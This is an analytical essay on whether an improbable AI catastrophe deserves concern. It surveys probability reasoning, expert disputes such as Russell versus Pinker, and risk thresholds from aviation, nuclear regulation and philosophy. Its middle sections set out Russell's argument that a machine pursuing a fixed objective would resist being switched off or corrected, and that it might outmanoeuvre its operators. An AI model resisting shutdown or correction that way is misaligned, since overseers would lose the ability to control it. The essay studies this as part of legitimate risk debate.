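# Improbable Catastrophes and Deliberate Human Effort: When Is a Small Risk Worth Worrying About?

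## What does it mean to call a catastrophe possible but too improbable to worry about?

The argument from improbability is the claim that a catastrophe which could happen, but very probably will not, deserves no concern or no resources. People make it about asteroid impacts, physics experiments, nuclear reactors and, over the past decade, artificial intelligence (AI). The catastrophes in question are either global, meaning that they kill a large share of humanity, or existential, meaning that they end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Although hardly anyone disputes that such events would be terrible, people disagree about whether the chance of one can be too small to give anyone a reason to act, and whether that chance stays small while many people are working to build the thing that could cause it.

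Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The catastrophe is possible.
2. Its probability is very small.
3. It is reasonable to ignore very small probabilities.
4. Therefore the catastrophe warrants no concern.

The conclusion follows only if "very small" means the same thing in the second and third premises, and in conversation it often does not. A 1% chance of rain is small, but a 1% chance that an airliner crashes on its next flight is enormous, so a listener may accept each premise by a different standard. The argument therefore needs a negligibility threshold, a probability below which people treat a risk as zero (lawyers and regulators call such a risk "de minimis"), and a reason to think the risk lies below it. A critic can reject the second premise, which is a factual claim, and still accept the third, which is about how people ought to act, or vice versa.

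Writers often confuse the argument with three different claims. The first is that the catastrophe is impossible. This denies the argument's first premise and needs no threshold, but it is hard to establish because it requires ruling out every way the catastrophe could happen. The second is that the catastrophe is too far off. This concerns timing, since an event can be nearly certain and still sixty years away, and distance justifies waiting only if the preparations will take less time than remains. The third is that there is no evidence for the catastrophe. This describes what is known, and it supports a low probability only if evidence would have turned up by now if the danger were real.

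Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, separates some of these objections as they apply to AI. He lists "Too Far" under objections about priorities and "Superintelligence is Impossible" under technical ones (a superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task). The entry closest to plain improbability is "Superintelligence Would (Probably) Not Be Catastrophic". A longer survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), also titled *AI Risk Skepticism*, adds a group of objections in which uncertainty alone is the reason not to worry. Neither work is neutral, and the second sorts objections by the kind of mistake they supposedly contain. The sorting is still useful, because a reply to the objection that superintelligence is too far off does not answer the objection that it is impossible.

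### Possibility, probability and loss

An event is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the website of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Roberts objects that extreme AI scenarios rely on logical possibility, the weaker kind. He argues that physical limits can "cut off the very long tail of AI risk". Such limits do rule out a machine with unlimited computing power. But his ultimate limit, the point at which a computer would collapse into a black hole, is about 10^37 processors, while training GPT-4 took roughly 10^4. He grants that this limit probably makes no practical difference if AI is simply a very powerful technology.

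Probability commonly means either a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is the share of similar cases in which something happens over a long run, such as the number of engine failures per million flights. A degree of belief is how confident a person is, given the evidence. Human extinction can happen only once, so there is no long run of cases to count, and its probability is a degree of belief. People in the AI industry call their own estimate "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes p(doom) as a best guess and says no scientific method exists for determining the odds. The same is true of low estimates, so someone who calls the risk negligible is also stating a degree of belief and should give reasons for it.

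One reason to call a catastrophe improbable is a low base rate, which is how often such an event has happened in a comparable set of past cases, called the reference class. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that because the base rate of human extinction is zero, any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero. It also concedes that the past is of limited help. The base rate depends on the choice of reference class, and nobody would have been alive to record a past human extinction.

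Conditional probability, written P(X|Y), is the probability of X given that Y is true. It shows how much a lack of evidence should lower the estimated probability of a danger. Suppose someone gives a danger a 10% chance of being real, and a real danger would have a 90% chance of showing no sign yet. Seeing no sign then lowers the estimate only to about 9%. If a real danger would instead have a 90% chance of having shown itself by now, seeing no sign lowers the estimate to about 1%.

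Conditional probability also matters when someone argues that a catastrophe is improbable because it requires a long chain of events. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who says that doomsday scenarios "involve a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any one of which could fail. Requiring many steps can indeed make an outcome unlikely. Five independent steps, each with a probability of one half, have about a 3% chance of all happening. But the correct calculation multiplies the probability of each step given the steps before it. If the first step has a probability of one half, and each later step has a probability of nine tenths once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a probability of about 33%. Other routes to the same outcome add to its total probability. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy instead reply to Shermer that AI already does harm,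 which does not address his argument about an apocalypse.

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected loss of 8,000 deaths. The actual outcome will be either no deaths or eight billion, but expected loss lets us compare an improbable disaster with a common one. The third premise of the argument leaves out the size of the harm.

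Finally, a probability means little without a period of time. If a catastrophe has probability p in any one year, the chance of escaping it that year is 1 − p, the chance of escaping it n years running is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that it happens at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. Over a hundred years this gives:

| Chance in one year | Chance in a century |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% |
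| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 63% |

A yearly risk of one in a thousand sounds ignorable, but the same risk expressed over a lifetime sounds alarming. Converting the yearly figure to a lifetime one this way assumes that the yearly risk stays constant, which is roughly true for asteroids but doubtful for a technology that its makers keep changing.

### Who has argued this way about AI

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni claimed in *MIT Technology Review* that experts do not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. His evidence was a survey that asked only when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 people responded, or 41% of those asked. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni treated anything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon. His case therefore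 rested on most respondents thinking superintelligence was too far off and a quarter thinking it was impossible, and none of them gave a probability of catastrophe.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made this the main point of their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell had taken part in the survey, and his answer of "more than 25 years" was counted as a lack of worry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticising, had drawn on a survey that did ask about outcomes. More than half of its respondents, who were among the most cited researchers in the field, gave at least a 15% chance to a result that was "on balance bad" or worse, a category much wider than extinction. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's reasoning would also dismiss concern about climate change. In his response,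 Etzioni welcomed their agreement that scientists should judge such claims on data, but he did not address the point about the time horizon.

His other statements confirm that he was mainly concerned with timing. Inverse quoted him as saying that malevolent AI is reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years and more. In a later article he listed warning signs that advanced AI is close, and a forum summary, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, mentions fully self-driving cars and AI doctors among them. This position is more careful than the 2016 headline, but it may not stay true, so anyone who holds it has to keep checking for signs that advanced AI is near.

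A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," it said, and it called instead for discussion of "actual risks". This contrast assumes that existential risks are not actual ones, so the editorial combines the no-evidence claim with a claim about priorities. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) quotes the editorial and answers with the rule from safety engineering that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. He offers the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the probability that may be ignored. Price takes no side on how large the AI risk is, but he objects that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to be as sure as a dismissal requires.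 His rule bears on the third premise, and a reader who accepts it can still think that an AI catastrophe is improbable enough to ignore.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers made a fuller version of the argument the same year in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema*. They accept the first premise outright, calling extinction by a rogue superintelligence "not an impossibility". In defense of the second, they note that species have wiped out other species by competing for resources, hunting and altering the environment, and argue that AI is in no position to do any of these because it depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. They argue that it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which does not exist and which people would have to build step by step, with a chance to intervene at each step. They support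 the third premise by arguing that money and attention are limited, and they compare the opposing view to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs any probability above zero.

The objection to infinite penalties is a good one, but it does not apply to the loss of eight billion lives, which is finite. If a loss is finite, a small enough probability makes the expected loss very small. Richards and colleagues also draw a milder conclusion than the one in step 4 above. They want some research on extinction to continue, and deny only that it belongs among the world's top priorities.

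Later statements tend to mix the versions. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) calls the prospect of general intelligence and superintelligence "remote", which can mean either improbable or distant, and says there is "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents are close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. It infers that plenty of time remains, so its argument rests mainly on the danger being "too far off". Such evidence describes AI agents only at the time it is cited. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports a similar view from a contributor to *MIT Technology Review*, who sees no realistic pathway to extinction from present-day AI, a view that leaves out future systems.

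The argument reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Spread evenly, that is more than 1% a year.

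The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied the next day that nobody need worry about "that particular scenario", meaning extinction by 2030. This is close to saying that the catastrophe is too improbable to worry about, though only up to that date. Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but he finds no serious account of how it would then kill everyone. The security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade told Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* that the arguments "just don't really hold water". The computer scientist Toby Walsh gives separate reasons for each scenario, which most dismissals do not. As summarized in The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, he doubts an engineered plague because highly transmissible viruses tend to be less lethal, and he thinks the remaining nuclear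 weapons could still kill roughly half of humanity.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz's position is hard to reconcile with the second premise. She thinks the low forecasts are probably nearer the truth, but also that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the figures she has in mind: 30.5% for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, from nine forecasters in 2023, and 0.38% for extinction by the end of this century, from a larger group. Part of the gap arises because the forecasts answer different questions, but even as yearly rates from 2023 they are about 0.2% and 0.005%, a fortyfold difference. If people are clueless, they cannot know that the probability is small, so her scepticism counts against confident dismissal as much as against confident alarm. The science writer Philip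 Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), avoids this difficulty by leaving the numbers out. He writes that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing", by which he means the industry's power to set the terms of debate. He may be right about the industry, but that does not show how large the risk is.

Michael Hiltzik's Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) rests its denial on the argument that everything people attribute to an AI system comes down to human activity. Hiltzik cites researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, who studied extinction by nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate climate manipulation. They found that each would require human action against severe constraints, but acknowledged that such threats "cannot be ruled out". Gulf News reports that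 RAND's reassurance about nuclear weapons holds only "at present" and could lapse if militaries build AI into their decision-making. The *Noema* essay similarly argues that extinction is improbable because it needs an automated economy that nobody has yet built. In each case the low probability depends on what people choose to make, and some people are spending a great deal of money and effort on building the machines in question. It is an open question whether a catastrophe is still too improbable to worry about when people are trying to build what it requires.

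## Do the comparisons with black holes, Mars and asteroids hold up?

People who think an AI catastrophe is too improbable to worry about often compare it with something that nobody worries about, and their critics reply with other comparisons. Stuart Russell has collected many of these exchanges. In his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, which condenses part of his book *Human Compatible*, he answers a remark about Mars with a comparison to an asteroid and mocks an argument about pocket calculators.

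Analogies work best against general rules. If someone holds that a danger fifty years away never calls for action today, one distant danger that plainly does call for action refutes the rule, even if it has nothing else in common with AI. The Slate Star Codex blog's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* praises Russell's skill at this technique, known as "proving too much", which involves showing that an argument, if sound, would also prove something absurd. Analogies are much weaker as evidence of how likely something is. If a black hole near the Earth is improbable for a particular reason, the comparison is evidence about AI only if that reason also applies to AI.

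### Black holes in near-Earth orbit

In *The Future of AI*, the slides of a lecture at Berkeley, Russell lists several poor arguments, including one that compares superintelligent AI to a black hole materialising in near-Earth orbit. The black hole could end the human species, but nobody worries about it, so the argument is that we need not worry about AI either. Russell does not name who made this argument, and his slides do not include an answer to it. One possible answer is that physicists are not trying to put a black hole there, and that if they were, we would ask them whether it was safe.

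People are calm about black holes because no known process would make one suddenly appear beside the Earth, and nobody is trying to make one there. According to Scientific American's *Has Anyone Created a Black Hole on Earth?*, nobody has, and doing so is beyond current technology. If thousands of physicists had a large budget to make one, people would need another reason to be calm. When critics feared that a particle collider might produce tiny black holes, physicists published a detailed safety analysis, which *Probing the Improbable* (2008) describes.

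Russell gave the same kind of answer in a 2020 debate with the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. Pinker was attacking the idea that an enormous harm deserves attention however small its probability. By that reasoning, he said, people should also try to prevent the evolution of toxic killer gerbils that nibble everyone to death. Russell asked whether Pinker would still dismiss the concern if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding billions of such gerbils. His reply depends on changing the example from gerbils that evolve to gerbils that people breed.

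The reply and the answer about physicists share a weakness. Both imagine a project whose product is known to be harmful, whether toxic killer gerbils or a black hole next to the Earth. AI companies are trying to make useful machines, and the dispute is about whether those machines would be dangerous. The comparisons therefore assume what the critic of AI still has to prove. They do show that a large organised effort is a good reason to ask about safety, since asking takes little work compared with the effort itself.

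Pinker is also right that being able to describe a way for everyone to die is not enough to justify spending money to guard against it, or there would be no end to the spending. Russell appealed to the money already going into AI, not to the view that any probability above zero is enough. There is no similar investment in wild gerbils or in black holes that appear from nowhere.

### Overpopulation on Mars

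In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worry about dangerous AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell sees two arguments in the remark. The first is that the problem is too far off, which he answers with the asteroid discussed below. The second appeals to the intuition that people are very unlikely even to try to move billions of people to Mars. Russell argues that the analogy is false here, because people are already devoting huge resources to making AI more capable while giving very little thought to what happens if they succeed. He instead compares this work to a plan to move the human race to Mars that ignores what people will breathe, drink or eat when they arrive. In an earlier version of this comparison, in the slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, humanity is already spending billions on the move.

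The Mars comparison is fairer than the one with gerbils. The people who plan the move want something good and overlook a condition of survival, which is close to what Russell thinks AI researchers are doing. But the comparison is still too strong, because we know that people would die without air, and we have no comparable certainty about AI.

Some AI researchers have considered the matter, including Russell himself, who had founded a centre at Berkeley to work on it. But in an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), an ethics institute in New York, he said that nobody had offered "even a plausible story" about how a less intelligent species could control more intelligent machines for ever. His complaint is about the lack of a solution, so a sceptic cannot answer it by pointing out that people are working on the problem.

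Part of Ng's remark is still reasonable. Overpopulation on Mars would develop slowly and visibly. A colony of a million people growing by 2% a year would take about 350 years to reach a billion. If dangerous AI developed just as slowly and visibly, waiting would be sensible. Russell, who pictures people gasping on arrival, assumes it would not, and neither comparison shows which assumption is right.

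Ng's remark can also mean that early work would be wasted. An engineer who set out in 1890 to prevent mid-air collisions would have known nothing of radio or radar, and little of what he wrote would have helped an air traffic controller. Richards and colleagues make the point more generally in *Noema*, arguing that the unknowns grow so fast with distance into the future that planning around long-range AI forecasts is impractical. This objection is stronger against detailed plans than against requirements that hold for any design. Russell's example fits the second case well, because people can know that settlers will need air long before anyone draws the first building. He thinks one such requirement for AI is that designers stop giving machines fixed objectives. If he is right, the work could begin before anyone knew what the finished machines would look like.

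### The asteroid due in 2069

Russell imagines that astronomers detect a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. People would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because they cannot say in advance how much time they need. He concludes that the right time to start on a problem depends both on when it will arrive and on how long a solution will take.

Delay can lower the chance of stopping the asteroid even if it is no nearer or more dangerous than anyone thought. Suppose the project to stop it has an equal chance of needing 10, 30 or 45 years. If the project starts in 2019, when Russell's article appeared, it is certain to finish in time. A start in 2030 leaves 39 years, which is enough in two cases out of three. A start in 2050 leaves 19 years, which is enough in only one case out of three.

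This refutes the claim that a distant danger can always wait. It also means that Russell's case did not depend on superintelligence being close. He told Pinker he was "reasonably confident" that it would arrive by the end of the century, which he described as later than most AI experts expected.

But Russell's asteroid comparison doesn't rebut the view that the catastrophe will probably never happen, because he stipulates that the asteroid is on course to hit. If it had one chance in a thousand of hitting, astronomers would probably track it more closely first, which is cheap, and put off the expensive work until they knew more. They can already do this for real asteroids, whose risk they measure. Watching for Oren Etzioni's warning signs of advanced AI amounts to the same policy, which is sensible as long as the warning comes early enough to prepare. If a solution takes thirty years and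 the last clear sign comes ten years before the danger, people who wait for that sign will start twenty years too late.

Unlike an asteroid, an AI system has makers, so people who fear it can ask them to change the design, slow down or stop, as well as defend themselves. In this respect, the comparison makes AI look harder to deal with than it is. It also leaves out that the makers' work may make the danger arrive sooner.

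### Calculators that did not take over

Russell says that some well-known AI researchers have argued that there is no reason to worry about superhuman AI, because electronic calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and they did not take over the world. He thinks this argument hardly merits refutation and offers none. His lecture slides add a similar argument, that horses are superhumanly strong and nobody demands a proof that they are safe.

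The argument is flawed because it uses machines that are superhuman at one narrow task as the reference class for machines that would be superhuman at nearly all of them. A calculator is safe mainly because it has no model of the world, makes no plans and only displays digits, and making it faster at multiplication changes none of this. Russell told the Carnegie Council that chess programs, similarly, never consider bribing the referee or hypnotising the opponent.

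In his debate with Pinker, Russell used the board game Go to explain what separates such machines from dangerous ones. A Go program sees the whole board, knows all the rules, and chooses among a couple of hundred legal moves for a couple of hundred turns. In ordinary life, a great deal is hidden and people have to learn the rules as they go. A human body has about 600 muscles, each of which can move perhaps ten times a second, so a plan that lasts many years involves trillions of small actions. Russell said AI researchers try to remove the restrictions of the board one at a time while keeping the superhuman quality of the decisions. Past machines therefore offer less reassurance as more of those restrictions are removed.

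Many of the comparisons held up in 2020. Russell said then that nobody could really hold a conversation with a smart speaker, and he predicted that language would be the achievement of the coming decade. Millions of people now converse with chatbots every day. Machines no longer have this limit, which was one reason the comparison with calculators was comforting, but losing it does not make them dangerous.

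The calculator is a counterexample to the careless claim that any machine that outperforms people must threaten them. Pinker made a similar but better argument when he denied that every complex system must work to preserve itself, observing that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet. Russell's answer is that a machine can have a reason to prevent being switched off without having a survival instinct. It only has to be pursuing an objective and able to foresee that it will fail if somebody switches it off. Pinker's point therefore holds for an iPhone, which can't foresee this, but not for a machine that plans.

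### How the cases compare

The table puts the same five questions to each case. The last row covers an AI system that outperforms people at nearly everything.

| Case | Is there a known mechanism for catastrophe? | Is anyone trying to make it? | Is there measurable progress? | How long would preparation take? | Could people correct a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black hole in near-Earth orbit | Yes for the damage, no for its sudden appearance | No | No | Unknown | Probably not |
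| Overpopulated Mars | Yes, but a slow one | Nobody is moving billions of people | Very little | Less time than the problem would take to develop | Yes, by sending fewer people |
| Asteroid due in 2069 | Yes | No, it is natural | Yes, astronomers can follow its path | Unknown, perhaps decades | Only before impact |
| Calculators | No | Yes, and they succeeded long ago | Nothing left to measure | None needed | Yes |
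| Superhuman AI | Several proposed, all disputed | Yes, though nobody is aiming at the catastrophe | Yes in ability, less clearly in control | Unknown | Disputed |

AI differs most clearly from the black hole and Mars in the columns about effort and progress. Russell's replies rely on those differences, and his case there is strong. We don't know how long it would take to prepare for AI or for the asteroid, so the asteroid comparison is a good answer to people who would wait to prepare for AI.

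The disputed entries are those about mechanism and correction. Many AI researchers say that people could always switch off a dangerous system. Russell replies that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of that, and that switching it off would be about as easy as beating the champion Go program by putting stones on the right squares. His reply is persuasive if the machine is as far ahead of people in general as the program is at Go, but much less so if it is only somewhat more capable than its operators.

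Pinker proposed to "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control over anything. Russell answered that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault that made some arithmetic results wrong. The example shows that a very large number of tests can miss an error, but not how often that happens or how bad the missed error is likely to be.

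### The sceptic's best rejoinder

A sceptic can accept nearly all of Russell's replies and still doubt that a very powerful AI would cause a catastrophe, because the replies show only that people may well build one.

The point is easier to see with the probabilities written out. If the catastrophe can happen only once somebody has built the machine, then

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe | built).

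A large black hole is very unlikely to appear near the Earth, but if one did, disaster would be almost certain. The imagined physicists raise only the chance that one appears, and that is enough to make the case alarming. With AI, deliberate effort also raises the chance that somebody builds the machine, but the chance of disaster afterwards is unknown. Suppose effort raises the chance of building it from 0.1% to 50%, making the overall risk 500 times higher. If a finished machine has a one in ten chance of causing catastrophe, the overall risk is now 5%, which nobody should ignore. If that chance is one in a million, the overall risk is one in two million. We cannot work out from analogies about effort which of these figures is closer to the truth.

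Pinker replied that plenty of money was going into AI, but none into machines with orders to cure cancer and the power to kidnap people for experiments. He expected engineers to build tools for specific problems, and thought that a machine that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would be unintelligent by definition. Since then, companies have put a good deal of effort into agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Pinker's description of where the money goes is therefore less accurate than it was, although an agent that writes software is still far from a machine with the power to kidnap people.

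Russell's argument about what a finished machine would do does not come from the analogies. He starts from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it. People will always leave out things they care about, because nobody thinks to list them. He said that no such list would mention the colour of the sky, yet many people would be very upset if somebody changed it. A powerful machine will tend to push the omitted things to an extreme whenever that helps even slightly with the listed ones. It will also resist correction, which would interfere with its objective. Adding more goals does not solve the problem, because any number of goals amounts to a single ranking of possible futures, and that ranking will still be wrong somewhere.

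The best evidence for this argument comes from ordinary software. Russell recalled Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Facebook, telling him that someone would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful system the wrong objective and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about maximising clicks, LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years earlier because it was the wrong objective. So a capable company had made the mistake that LeCun thought only a fool would make, though a sceptic can fairly point out that it also noticed and changed the objective. How much damage the mistake did is uncertain. Russell blames such algorithms for disastrous effects on democracy, but the Slate Star Codex review cites studies in which YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers.

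In the same debate, Russell conceded that if he were simply betting on the future, he would not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, followed either by strong restrictions or by a way to make the machines safe. He and Pinker both expected things to turn out well, but for different reasons. Pinker relied on the ordinary good sense of engineers, whereas Russell thought that engineers avoid a failure only when somebody has pointed it out. On Russell's view, the risk is low only if some people keep worrying about it, so a low estimate cannot be a reason for everybody to stop.

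Russell has since sounded less confident. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he described the head of an AI company who fears an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, and an industry in which a chief executive who tried to slow down would lose the job. Without regulation, according to the interview, the world is heading for "a much bigger disaster", meaning the end of humanity. His optimism in 2020 had depended on people responding to warnings with restrictions, and a company whose leader cannot slow down would struggle to do that.

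Russell's proposed remedy resembles the question that people would put to the imagined physicists. In *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt, he says that an open letter on the subject asked for a delay to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, rather than a ban. The delay would last until there is a way to make it safe that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. He would require companies to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people. This would need a standard of proof, but people would not have to agree first on how likely a disaster is. Russell admits that "safe" is hard to define for AI, though fairly simple to define for an aircraft.

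## How small must a probability be before it can be ignored?

Price's safety rule is that the worse a failure would be, the less probable it must be before anyone may ignore it. He sums this up as "big bang, low bar". If he is right, no single probability is small enough to ignore in every case.

His benchmark for AI, one accident in ten million flights, comes from a rough calculation. About 100,000 commercial flights take off every day, or 36.5 million a year, and he assumes about three of them have serious accidents, or roughly one in 12 million. A flight is a natural unit for an airline, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for AI. It could be the release of one system, a year of use or the whole history of the technology. The possible loss is also far bigger. If a plane accident kills 200 people, a one-in-ten-million chance comes to 0.00002 expected deaths per flight. For a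 catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, the same expected loss would require a probability of about 1 in 400 trillion, which nobody could demonstrate for a new technology. We can learn from the rule that a larger loss calls for a lower threshold, but not exactly how low it should be.

Price also thinks that people who want to set aside a possible extinction carry the heavier burden of proof, and that they must count the chance that they themselves are mistaken. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so harmful, while criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that advanced AI could not kill everyone, and the chance of it happening if she is wrong is one in a hundred. Even with that much confidence,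 the remaining risk is one in 10,000, a thousand times Price's benchmark.

The hospital can tolerate its false alarms because each one leads only to a few tests and a night in a bed. A false alarm about AI also does little harm if people respond by studying the danger, but it does much more if they give up a technology that would have cured diseases. Price's asymmetry is therefore a strong reason to investigate a catastrophe at very low probabilities, and a weaker reason to take measures against it that require large sacrifices.

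### One chance in a million, every year

Suppose some activity has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people alive, an expected loss of 8,000 lives a year. If a government is willing to spend $2 million to prevent one death, the same standard would justify spending up to $16 billion a year to remove this risk. But the activity adds only one in a million to each person's chance of dying this year, and hardly anyone changes their plans for that. Someone deciding whether to worry counts mainly their own death and can reasonably ignore the risk, but a government has to count everyone's.

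In nearly every year, nobody dies from such a catastrophe, so an official who looked only at past deaths would conclude that the $16 billion was wasted. The calculation treats the loss of eight billion people as a million times as bad as the loss of 8,000. Many people think extinction is worse than that because it also prevents every later generation from living, so they would act on even smaller probabilities.

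### The limits that regulators set

Regulators have had to set numerical limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites guidance from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The world's airlines make 100,000 flights a day. Assuming two hours per flight, they fly about 73 million hours a year, so a failure exactly at the limit would happen about once every 14 years. According to the same paper, in the British nuclear industry a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year (one plant running for one year) and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

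For a harm such as cancer, which can take decades to appear, people often discuss the risk over a lifetime instead. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) report in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that experts have found it hard to agree whether a lifetime risk of one in a million is negligible. Over an 80-year life, that is about one in 80 million a year, far less than an annual risk of one in a million, which would add up to about one in 12,500 over the same period.

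These limits support the argument from improbability less directly than they might seem to. They concern accidents that kill a limited number of people. Applying the "broadly acceptable" level to an event that kills everyone would mean accepting the 8,000 expected deaths a year worked out above. They are also limits on what people may accept, which Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish from what people may ignore. A patient who accepts a large risk of side effects because a medicine is worth it has weighed that risk, whereas ignoring a risk as de minimis means leaving it out of the weighing. An engineer can show that a reactor meets a limit of one in a million only by studying how it might fail, so even a risk far below the limit has already received a good deal of concern.

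Risk management for the most advanced AI systems is much less settled. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most AI-specific risk management standards were designed for narrow systems and predate the general-purpose systems that now cause most concern. The safety practices emerging for these newer systems often fit poorly with established risk management, and may even undermine it.

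Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation, and they count guidance from the European Commission, China's internet regulator and the American standards institute NIST among current efforts. They also find that this work lacks a stable scientific consensus to draw on. Someone who calls the risk from AI negligible therefore cannot show that it falls below an accepted limit, as an aircraft designer can. The lack of an accepted limit also makes it hard for a critic to show that a particular system is too risky.

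### Buffon's healthy man of 56

Some philosophers have looked for a probability cutoff that applies whatever is at stake. The idea goes back to a gambling puzzle called the St Petersburg game. Somebody flips a fair coin until it lands heads, then pays the player $2^n, where n is the number of flips. The player has a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected payout, and there are infinitely many of them, so the expected payout is infinite. Yet people would not pay a very large sum to play. According to Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), Nicolaus Bernoulli, the mathematician who introduced the game, proposed that players should ignore the very improbable outcomes.

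The naturalist Buffon argued in 1777 that any hope or fear with a probability below one in 10,000 should count as zero (English translation in Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010, *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*). He reasoned that people fear nothing more than death, yet a healthy man of 56 does not worry that he will die in the next 24 hours. According to Buffon's mortality tables, the odds against his dying in that time were 10,189 to one. Under Buffon's rule, only the first 13 possibilities in the St Petersburg game matter, and the game is worth $13.

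Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, approved of the method but doubted the figure. He wrote to Buffon that the tables include people who are already ill and do fear death, so the risk that healthy people disregard must be smaller, perhaps 1 in 100,000. The philosopher Condorcet later arrived at 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chances that a man of 47 and a man of 37 will die within a day. He argued that nobody would worry about a risk that small.

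All of them inferred what people should ignore from what people do ignore, and Buffon's own example shows why this is risky. If the man's risk stayed the same every day, he would have about a 30% chance of dying within ten years, which is a good reason to make a will. Buffon himself relied on daily risks adding up. To cure a man of buying a ticket every day in a lottery with 10,000 blanks and one prize, he proposed offering an even bet that the man would die before winning. The offer makes sense only because the daily chances of death add up, even though Buffon's rule counts each of them as zero.

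The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, revived the idea that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He argues that in some situations, always choosing the option with the highest expected value will very probably leave people needlessly poor and close to death. Kosonen reports his suggested cutoff as 1 in 2 quadrillion, though Monton regards the choice as subjective within reason. With that cutoff, the St Petersburg game would be worth $50.

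The last column below applies each figure to an event that would kill eight billion people, though most of the people who proposed these figures had other uses in mind.

| Whose figure | Probability | What it applies to | Expected deaths with eight billion lives at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Any hope or fear | 800,000 |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1 in 100,000 | Any hope or fear | 80,000 |
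| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Any hope or fear | 55,000 |
| British nuclear industry | 1 in 1 million | "Broadly acceptable" risk per plant-year | 8,000 |
| Price | 1 in 10 million | Flights, as a crude upper bound for AI | 800 |
| American aviation regulator | 1 in 1 billion | Failures per flight-hour | 8 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Any possibility | 0.000004 |

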